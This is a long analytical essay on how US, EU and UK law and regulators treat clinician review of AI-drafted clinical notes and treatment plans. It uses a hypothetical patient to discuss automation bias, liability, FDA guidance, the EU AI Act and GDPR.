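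That result makes following the tool look fairly safe, and a later experiment shows the danger of disagreeing with it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain bleed story, but 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, 50.0% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it.

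In the brain bleed case, participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned that half of its positive findings were false alarms. A service that audits its tools could therefore help its clinicians in court as well as in the clinic. A psychologist who rejects a tool's diagnosis could use the tool's error rate on similar patients and a brief note of the reason to show that they had considered the decision.

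The participants were online volunteers who read short scenarios. They heard no lawyers or expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. The scenarios also concerned treatment and scans, where the tool gave an answer that the physician could accept or reject. When a draft omits something, the reviewer has no such answer to reject. If Ms A's draft had flagged her partner's control of her money and the psychologist had deleted the sentence, the second experiment would be a fair guide to how jurors might react. It is less clear how they would judge a psychologist who failed to notice that the draft didn't mention it.

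Clinicians also have few court decisions to guide them. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports a search of American cases that found 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to software, some of them from outside health care. Few involved modern AI. Lawsuits take years and many settle privately, so rulings on AI scribes are likely to come long after their use becomes widespread.

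Fear of blame may distort review by keeping a psychologist from using their judgement about Ms A. A psychologist who expects trouble for disagreeing with the tool may leave in a sentence they doubt, while one who expects to be blamed for any AI error may rewrite sound drafts and introduce mistakes.

### The dispute over developers' responsibility

This argument reached the FDA in October 2026. The FDA (2026) had asked in August for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and it received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), their main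 argument is that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

Provider groups had already been moving towards this position. In a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association asked for standards requiring vendors and developers to measure their devices' performance after hospitals start using them, citing model bias, hallucinations (AI fabrications) and drift (AHA, 2025). Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time, for example because its patients have changed. A tool that passed its tests may therefore get worse even if clinicians use it in the same way. MedTech Dive reported that other hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that monitoring was the manufacturers' job, pointing to the growing number of AI tools.

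There are good reasons for this view. If a scribe tends to lose remarks that patients make only once, its developer can find the pattern across thousands of test interviews and correct it for every hospital, while Ms A's clinician sees only one missing sentence. A small clinic has no staff to test a language model and may not know when the supplier has changed it.

Business groups accept that devices should be safe and effective but resist broad new duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It asks for clear criteria with worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise describe similar products differently. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around the boundaries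 instead of the risk. It also warns that badly judged rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said in comments reported by RAPS in January 2025 that the FDA needed no new powers until someone had shown a gap in its existing ones. In a letter, the Consumer Technology Association concedes that there are few established ways to decide who should monitor these tools once they are in use. It prefers that companies, hospitals and the regulator work out the rules together, without "burdensome regulatory mandates".

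Developers can also fairly say that they don't control how hospitals review their products' output. The hospital decides whether clinicians can open the transcript, how long they have to check it, and whether a supervisor may sign for an interview they did not attend. If the developer had to answer for every error, the hospital would have less reason to make these decisions well. RAPS reported that FDA advisers debated at one of their meetings whether accountability belongs with manufacturers or with the health systems that use their products.

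The two sides come closest to disagreeing over the reviewer. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider the "presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between an output and a clinical decision. This is reasonable in principle, since a doctor who checks a dose makes the patient safer. But if a reviewer's presence reduces the evidence a developer must produce, the developer benefits from every signature, including those of people who could not have found the error. Qualifications are a poor measure of whether a reviewer can find an error. Ms A's supervisor may be highly qualified and still have no way of knowing about her partner. The FDA would do better to ask what the reviewer can see, how long they have, and how many planted errors they catch under those conditions.

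Even if the provider groups got everything they asked for, clinicians could still face malpractice claims. The FDA decides what companies must show to sell a device, while American courts decide who pays for an injury, mostly under state law. One of the FDA's ideas is to compare a device with a reference clinician, but Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this would fit with questions of liability. Some drafting tools may not count as medical devices. A Utah draft bill would hold the company behind a clinical AI responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

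The most sensible division makes each party responsible for the errors it could reasonably have prevented. The developer would answer for a scribe that regularly omits important remarks, and for failing to warn hospitals about it. The hospital would answer for asking a supervisor to approve an hour-long interview in three minutes. The clinician who heard Ms A mention her partner would answer for not asking her about the remark.

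## What United States law asks of review

After someone is harmed, courts decide who should have caught the error. Federal law affects review much earlier, during product design, because software that lets clinicians review its advice for themselves can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA revised its interpretation of that exemption in January 2026 and is now considering how to regulate generative AI. A few states also place duties on clinicians who use generative AI.

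### When software is not a medical device

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the definition. Clinical decision support software is excluded if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

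1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It aims to let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

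FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The guidance is final, but it describes the agency's thinking and is not binding. The current version is dated 29 January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of it.

The FDA applies the criteria to each function of a product separately, so one product could contain a summary tool that is not a device and an alarm that is. Psychologists, clinical social workers and nurses count as health care professionals, but patients and carers do not. Software that recommended a treatment directly to Ms A would be a device, even if software that made the same recommendation to her psychologist would not be. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

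Congress also allowed the health secretary to bring a software function back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and take comments.

### Enabling review without checking it

Only the fourth criterion concerns review. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians this information:

- who should use the software, and for which patients
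- what data it needs, and of what quality
- how the developer built and tested it, in plain language, including the results of any clinical studies
- which facts about this patient bear on the recommendation, and what data was missing or unexpected.

Developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA also advises them not to overload clinicians and to present first the information that matters most for the decision.

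One of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device is a program that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them, and indicates when expected information is missing from the record.

The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The clinician can see which details from the patient's record the program used, but can't open the full study reports. It also doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient, or point out considerations such as warnings and contraindications. The FDA says this program is a device because a clinician can't independently review the basis for its ranking.

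The developer could fix these faults by adding the reports, the closest matches and the warnings. The program would then meet the fourth criterion even if no psychiatrist ever opened a report. The criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible and places no duty on the psychiatrist or the hospital. A developer doesn't have to record whether clinicians open the evidence, how long they spend on it, or how many errors they catch.

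In its examples of software that passes, the FDA says the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A hospital that gives a supervisor three minutes to approve an hour-long interview does not meet that expectation, but the software's legal status stays the same. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, which could show that clinicians can find and understand the evidence, but not that they would look for it when busy.

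There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the FDA can examine a product but can't watch every clinician who uses it, and software that shows its evidence at least makes review possible. But a tool can avoid FDA oversight because clinicians are supposed to review its advice, and nobody has to show that they do. In the Lahore trial, trained physicians still made more mistakes when the AI's advice contained errors, which is a good reason not to take their review for granted.

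The phrase "rely primarily" is also hard to reconcile with the case for deferring to whoever is more accurate, because a tool designed for clinicians to defer to falls outside the exception. This seems sensible, since such a tool should have to meet a higher standard of evidence than one they only consult.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its revised guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But Covington (2026), in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, notes that much of the earlier policy remains, and does not regard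 the revision as a fundamental move towards deregulation.

The table draws on the transcript and on the comparison in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation | Had to offer more than one | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
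| Risk scores | Counted against the software | Acceptable in some cases, such as a long-term risk of heart disease |
| Information about the patient | What clinicians commonly discuss | Also other relevant information, if accepted sources support its use |
| Automation bias | Third criterion | Fourth criterion |
| Time pressure | Third criterion | Mainly the fourth criterion |

The change on single recommendations is enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA does not intend to apply its rules even though the software may still legally be a device. The FDA could reverse the change by revising its guidance again. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) asked the agency in an August letter to make it permanent.

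The concession covers, for example, a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms and recent treatment, but not one that also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection. It covers a program that predicts future heart problems, but not one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours.

The FDA's new guidance still covers automation bias and time pressure, although some law firms reported that it had dropped both. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the clinician's decision is. It says automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore cannot meet the criterion.

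The 29 January version could add to the confusion. The FDA describes it as a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decision-making from two pages, to match the 6 January update. Time pressure no longer appears in the FDA's summary of the third criterion, but it remains under the fourth, and several examples of regulated software still cite both criteria.

Moving automation bias to the fourth criterion makes sense, because the concern is whether a clinician can review the advice properly. But the FDA's evidence for automation bias is thin. Cooley notes that the guidance still cites only one article on it, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Recent experiments with doctors would support the FDA's concern much better, and would also show that the problem isn't limited to emergencies, since the Lahore physicians had time to check the advice.

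### Three tools for Ms A

Suppose a company sells Ms A's clinic three tools. One summarises her notes, another writes a formulation with a treatment plan, and the third sends an urgent alert if she seems likely to attempt suicide. The FDA's examples give a fair idea of how it would treat them.

| Criterion | Summary of her notes | Formulation and treatment plan | Urgent suicide-risk alert |
|---|---|---|---|
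| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Met if it uses only her notes |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Doubtful if the model's sources are unknown | Probably met |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Met | Met if it offers options, doubtful if it gives one plan | Not met |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Probably met if the notes are available | Depends on the evidence it shows | Not met |
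| Likely status | Not a device | Depends on its design | Device |

#### The summary

The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that meet the third criterion. The fourth criterion barely applies to a summary that makes no recommendation, especially if the psychologist can open the notes. A scribe that only turns recorded speech into text is also probably outside the first criterion's restriction. That would change if it analysed the sound of Ms A's voice for signs of illness, because the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from recorded speech as a device.

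The tool would therefore not have to pass any FDA test for omissions, even though it could leave out Ms A's remark about her partner. The guidance does recommend that software base its advice on inputs that "do not omit material information". This could matter if the company's second tool wrote its treatment plan from the summary, because its input would then lack the remark. The second tool might warn the psychologist about an empty field, such as the date Ms A stopped sertraline, but it could not warn them that the remark was missing.

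#### The formulation and treatment plan

The FDA's closest example looks favourable to this tool. In it, a program writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the patient's diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and preferences. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for the program, provided that a professional is expected to review, revise and finalise the plan.

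That concession applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate. In another example, the FDA accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Ms A's low mood has at least two other plausible explanations, which call for different responses. If a tool offered only therapy for perfectionism, it would be hard to show that no other plan was appropriate.

The tool would have a better case if it offered several explanations, each with the relevant interview passages, the guidelines behind the suggested treatment, and the facts still unestablished. A general language model that produced the same options from unidentified training data would still have trouble with the second and fourth criteria, because the FDA expects medical information to come from verifiable sources. The law therefore gives developers a reason to build some of the features that help reviewers.

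#### The suicide-risk alert

The FDA treats software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. An urgent suicide alert is similar because it gives a specific warning, and the clinician may have to act before having time to examine the reasons for it.

The alert rightly faces the strictest scrutiny, because a missed warning could be fatal for Ms A. But the psychologist may have weeks to question the formulation and still sign it in two minutes, and the FDA would probably never have examined the tool that wrote it.

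### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency's page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the FDA is not proposing any policy change and that the paper does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

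#### Risk

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The scale for activity has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The scale for harm runs from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The FDA would count sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few.

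Liu and Liu's autonomy scale rates a formulation low because it takes no action itself. The FDA's grid corrects this weakness by rating harm separately. On that grid, a treatment plan for Ms A would be more directive than a summary, and it could also rate higher for harm if it might lead her psychologist to overlook danger at home.

#### Tests of competence

The FDA compares its proposed tests with the assessment of doctors, who take exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers. A developer would first have to test the finished product, not just its underlying language model, on benchmarks covering up to ten areas, depending on the product's use and risk.

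Several of these areas match the faults in Ms A's draft. One covers gathering and analysing information, including whether the software settles on an explanation too early. Another covers uncertainty, where false confidence about contested information is a safety failure. A formulation tool could fail in both areas by stating that perfectionism maintains Ms A's low mood. A third covers communication, including automation bias, though a test without human reviewers could measure only whether the wording seems likely to encourage that bias.

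The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it alongside current care without showing anyone its output
- testing it with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- studying its use in care as it happens.

Hiding the output from clinicians protects patients during the test, but it can't show how clinicians would respond to a mistake. Consultations with actors would be better for that, because researchers could plant errors in the drafts.

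The paper also considers how to mark answers when there is no single right one. The developer might compare the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". Neither standard suits formulation very well. Experienced clinicians often explain the same patient differently, so comparing the software with a panel's consensus could penalize a sound explanation for being in the minority. It would be fairer to ask the panel whether the evidence supports each explanation and whether the tool missed anything important.

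#### Tools the paper may not reach

Covington notes that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, and Innolitics adds that documentation tools may not. The tests might therefore not apply to the scribe that wrote Ms A's draft, even though they cover faults like the ones in it.

Companies also have a reason to avoid FDA regulation. In September 2026, the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. A health department spokesperson said the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics cites a December 2025 clearance for UpDoc, which includes a language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, which may be why the department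 did not count it.

Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, is already in an FDA pilot that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. Delivering therapy is a much more active role than drafting a note for a psychologist to check.

### What the comments dispute

Apart from the dispute over developers' responsibility, commenters and other observers disagree about what to test, when to test it, and whether the FDA has the authority.

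The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it might suggest that software passing a set of tests has a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information, identifying treatments and recognising when a patient needs urgent help, and reporting where the software is unreliable. These results would be more useful to a reviewer than a single overall score. The FDA's ten areas already separate many of these abilities, so the FDA and the Chamber disagree less than their dispute over the word suggests.

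The FDA and the Chamber differ more clearly over software for patients. The FDA suggests that this software may carry more risk because patients can't easily check its output. The Chamber does not want the agency to assume this, and argues that a tool that raises points for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a drug today. The distinction is reasonable, but the appointment protects the patient only if the clinician examines the tool's advice during it.

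The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model at one moment. Lenz is more cautious, noting that the FDA has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to accept them in practice. Some forms of monitoring may also require new legal powers.

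Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Relying on monitoring would be risky for summaries and formulations unless the monitors compared outputs with the source records.

Another difficulty is that many products run on a different company's language model, which that company may update without the product maker choosing the change. The FDA suggests that model companies could confidentially file details of their training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates, which device makers could then cite. But filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that these companies have "limited incentive to disclose".

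Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and worry about confusion between regulators. States license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a system that diagnoses and prescribes could fall under both. The wider argument about FDA regulation predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its approval routes, while device makers thought its existing powers were enough.

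### State laws on review

Some states have made review a separate legal duty. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. AI may generate treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

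Under this law, Ms A's psychologist could not adopt a machine-written plan to treat perfectionism without reviewing it. But the Act doesn't define what a review involves, so it leaves open whether the psychologist must consult the interview or may read only the plan. The Act lets AI help prepare client records, including therapy notes, while the professional keeps full responsibility. A formulation without a plan might count as part of the record, although its explanation would influence any later plan.

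A therapist in Illinois who wants to use AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and obtain consent. Ms A could then ask whether the software would only write notes or also suggest why she is unhappy. The Act also bars therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states, which could create problems for a suicide-risk alert. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist and a psychologist at the same clinic could face different rules.

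California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, covers clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. The clinics must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message first. Messages about matters such as appointments and bills are exempt.

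Suppose Ms A writes to her clinic about the side effects of sertraline, and AI drafts the reply. The clinic must include the notice if it sends the reply unread, but not if a nurse has read and reviewed it, even if the nurse missed an error. The exemption is sensible because it gives clinics a reason to have someone review AI drafts before patients see them, and because patients might start to ignore a notice that appeared on every message. But it also removes a warning that could have led Ms A to question the reply. A clinic could avoid this by keeping the notice and adding that a nurse had reviewed the message.

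### Decision support in health records

Federal rules on electronic health records instead give clinicians information about the model behind the advice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs a certification programme for record systems, adopted these rules in a 2024 regulation known as HTI-1. From January 2025, certified systems that supply predictive decision support had to let users see 31 facts about each tool. These include its intended use, its training data, and how well it performed in tests of validity and fairness.

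These facts could help a clinic decide whether to use a tool for patients like Ms A. They would help much less in checking her draft, because the same information applies to every patient. A psychologist could read all 31 entries and still not know that the draft left out Ms A's partner. The rule also applies to the developers of certified record systems, so it does not require the psychologist to read anything.

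Even this information may not last, because in December 2025 the office proposed removing the requirement as part of HTI-5, a wider reduction in its certification rules. The proposal does not change the law until the office issues a final rule, so clinics should check the current regulation before relying on it. They can also write the same disclosures into their contracts with suppliers and ask for the tool's rate of omissions, measured against full interviews, which the federal list does not include.

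## What European Union and British law asks of review

US law can exempt software from regulation as a medical device if it lets clinicians review its advice, but European Union (EU) law has no such exemption. If a device counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, its maker must design it so that people can oversee it, and the hospital must assign someone able to do so. These duties will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

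Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In July 2026 its regulator confirmed that software intended only to summarise consultations falls outside medical device law, so the clinician's check is the main safeguard for those summaries.

### Which drafting tools are medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions, labels and advertising are the main evidence of that purpose. Software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it, so a word processor is not one even when a psychiatrist types a letter on it.

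In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French prescribing software under an earlier directive. It held that a function that used a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, even though it did not act on the patient's body, but that software that only stored or transmitted patient data was not a medical device.

An AI summary doesn't calculate a dose, but it does more than store the interview, because the model selects which facts to keep. If the maker sells it purely for documentation, it is probably not a medical device.

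Devices fall into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers can generally certify class I software themselves, but an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess anything higher.

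A clinician's review does not lower the risk class, because Rule 11 is written for software whose output people read and use to make decisions.

### When a device becomes high-risk AI

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI devices meet this test, but some self-certified class I devices may not. A tool that Rule 11 puts in class IIa is therefore high-risk.

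The Act's separate list of sensitive uses can also make a tool high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes emotion recognition on that list. The Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, so a scribe that judged Ms A's distress from the sound of her voice could be high-risk, but one that used only the words in the transcript probably would not be high-risk on this ground.

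A hospital that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to recommend treatments may unintentionally take on the maker's duties. If this use gives the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, the Act treats the hospital as the "provider", its term for the maker.

### What the maker must build

If a company sells Ms A's clinic a high-risk tool that drafts formulations and treatment plans, Article 14 requires the company to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build safeguards into the tool, specify safeguards for the clinic to carry out, or both. The safeguards must suit the tool's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

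As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the tool must enable the people overseeing it to do five things.

1. Understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results. Ms A's psychologist would need to know, for example, that the tool tends to leave out remarks a patient makes only once.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names explicitly. It stresses this for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as a formulation does.
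3. Interpret the output correctly. The psychologist should be able to tell whether Ms A described herself as a perfectionist or the tool inferred it.
4. Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The psychologist must be free to delete the claim about perfectionism, or to write the formulation without the tool.
5. Intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. This matters little for a draft waiting on a screen, but a good deal for a tool that sends referrals by itself.

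A delete key would be almost enough to meet the fourth requirement. The first requirement matters more when a summary leaves something out, such as the remark about Ms A's partner.

Article 14 does not specify how a tool should reveal omissions. Read strictly, it would require the company to give the psychologist the full interview and perhaps mark the passages the draft did not use, though on a lenient reading a note in the manual that drafts may be incomplete could be enough. Harmonised technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply, could settle the question, but the key standards were not ready when the EU decided to postpone these duties.

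### What the hospital must do

Article 26 separately requires the hospital or clinic, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

A trainee who is not allowed to reject a draft lacks the authority. Ms A's supervisor has the authority and probably the competence, but three minutes without a transcript is poor support for checking a draft based on an hour-long interview.

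The Act does not define "support". The term seems to include time and access to the source record, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital could argue that this lets it decide how much time a supervisor gets. Courts have not been able to settle the point because the duty does not yet apply.

The table separates the main duties of the two parties.

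| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain the tool's accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Follow them |
| Oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Assign capable people and support them |
| Data | Use suitable data to train and test the tool | Supply relevant input, where the hospital controls it |
| Records | Make the tool log events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
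| Problems | Monitor performance after sale and correct faults | Monitor use, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

Neither column includes a duty to tell Ms A that software drafted her formulation. The Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is on the list of sensitive uses. If the software is a medical device that is not on that list, Ms A would have to rely on data protection law and the clinic's own policy to find out.

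### Whether anyone can be that vigilant

Critics can fairly object that Article 14 relies on people to stay alert for rare errors in output that is usually right, which people do badly. Training does not reliably prevent automation bias, as the Lahore trial showed. A hospital could nominally comply by naming an overseer, then blame that person for an error almost anyone would have missed.

Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 requires the maker to enable effective oversight, and does not require perfect attention from anyone. The Act also requires risk management, testing and accuracy, so the reviewer is not meant to be the only protection. Under Article 26, a hospital that names an overseer must also give them adequate support.

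The reply is right about the text, but it would help Ms A only if somebody checked that oversight worked. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and a company might try to satisfy the part on automation bias with a banner warning that AI makes mistakes. But *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and says manufacturers should reduce risk through design first.

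EU standards could follow the same principle by requiring makers to test whether reviewers catch planted errors under working conditions. A notified body could then check whether a system can be "effectively overseen".

### The delay to 2028 and the reform of device law

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cooley, the duties now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, and to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

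Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations wanted device makers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and that the European Parliament had proposed moving devices to the part of the AI Act where most of its high-risk rules do not apply directly. The final agreement rejected this, so makers must comply with both sets of rules. However, the European Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

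The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI feature that only assists users or improves convenience no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This could help the maker of a larger device that includes a summary feature, but probably not the maker of a stand-alone formulation tool, where the AI system is itself the device.

A model of a product that is lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay on the market without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppliers update language models often, so how many drafting tools qualify could depend on what counts as a "significant" change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, which could matter to some public hospitals.

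Hospitals' general duty to train their staff is also weaker in the meantime. From February 2025, the AI Act required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Cooley says that the Omnibus changed the wording so that the Commission and member states now "support and facilitate" this learning, which leaves each organisation with less to prove. Article 26 will still require training for people who oversee high-risk tools, but only from 2028, and it will not apply to a scribe that is never classed as high-risk.

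In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed revising the MDR to make device law the main framework for AI devices, with the AI Act applying to them only to a limited extent. The final text had not been settled when Taylor Wessing described the proposal in May 2026.

If the reform passes in that form, rules like those in Article 14 could reappear in device law, because they concern the product. The hospital's duties are at greater risk of being lost, because a notified body can examine whether a tool displays the transcript but does not visit Ms A's clinic to see whether the supervisor has time to read it.

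### When a signature makes a decision human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For decisions that use health data, the exceptions are limited to cases where the patient gives explicit consent or a law allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest.

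A summary of Ms A's interview is not a decision, but a clinic might use a tool's output to offer her a self-help programme instead of therapy, and that choice could affect her significantly.

A signature alone does not take such a decision outside Article 22. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

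Suppose Ms A's supervisor approves 20 of the tool's recommendations in an hour, has never changed one, and reads only the tool's draft about each patient. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the tool made those decisions, even though the supervisor has the authority to disagree.

The decision would be a human one if the supervisor first asked the interviewing clinician about Ms A's life at home and was ready to offer Ms A something else. This would be true even if the supervisor usually agreed with the tool, since the tool may usually be right.

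In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, a recommendation that a clinic follows almost automatically might count as the decision, even if a person signs it afterwards. The case was about credit, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning extends to health care.

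Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The test under the Act is whether the decision had "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act relaxed the rule for many kinds of decision but kept tighter restrictions on those that use health data.

Both versions concern who made the decision, not whether it was a good one. The supervisor could read everything, think hard and still wrongly settle on perfectionism, and Article 22 would not address the error.

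### Where Britain draws the line

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices across the UK. Its July 2026 guidance covers only England, Scotland and Wales, because EU device rules still apply in Northern Ireland. The guidance uses nine examples to show which ambient voice products are medical devices.

Five of the products are outside the rules. They include a scribe that summarises a conversation for a clinician to check before it enters the record, and a tool that drafts discharge letters from the conversation and existing notes. A tool that suggests clinical codes is also outside the rules if it only matches terms that someone actually used. The makers of these products do not intend them to add clinical information or advice of their own.

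The other four are medical devices. One offers "generated insights", such as possible diagnoses, alongside its summary. Its maker's disclaimer that the tool is not meant to replace traditional diagnosis does not change that status, because the maker also promotes the feature. Another product saves its own transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them.

In one example, a scribe does exactly the same thing as the unregulated summary tool but counts as a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Device law would apply to only one of the two products, even though both could make the same omissions.

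This was a change for the National Health Service (NHS). NHS England published the third and current version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on the same day as the MHRA's guidance. In the second version, NHS England had said that using generative AI to summarise would probably make a product a medical device, and that suppliers on its national registry needed at least class I registration.

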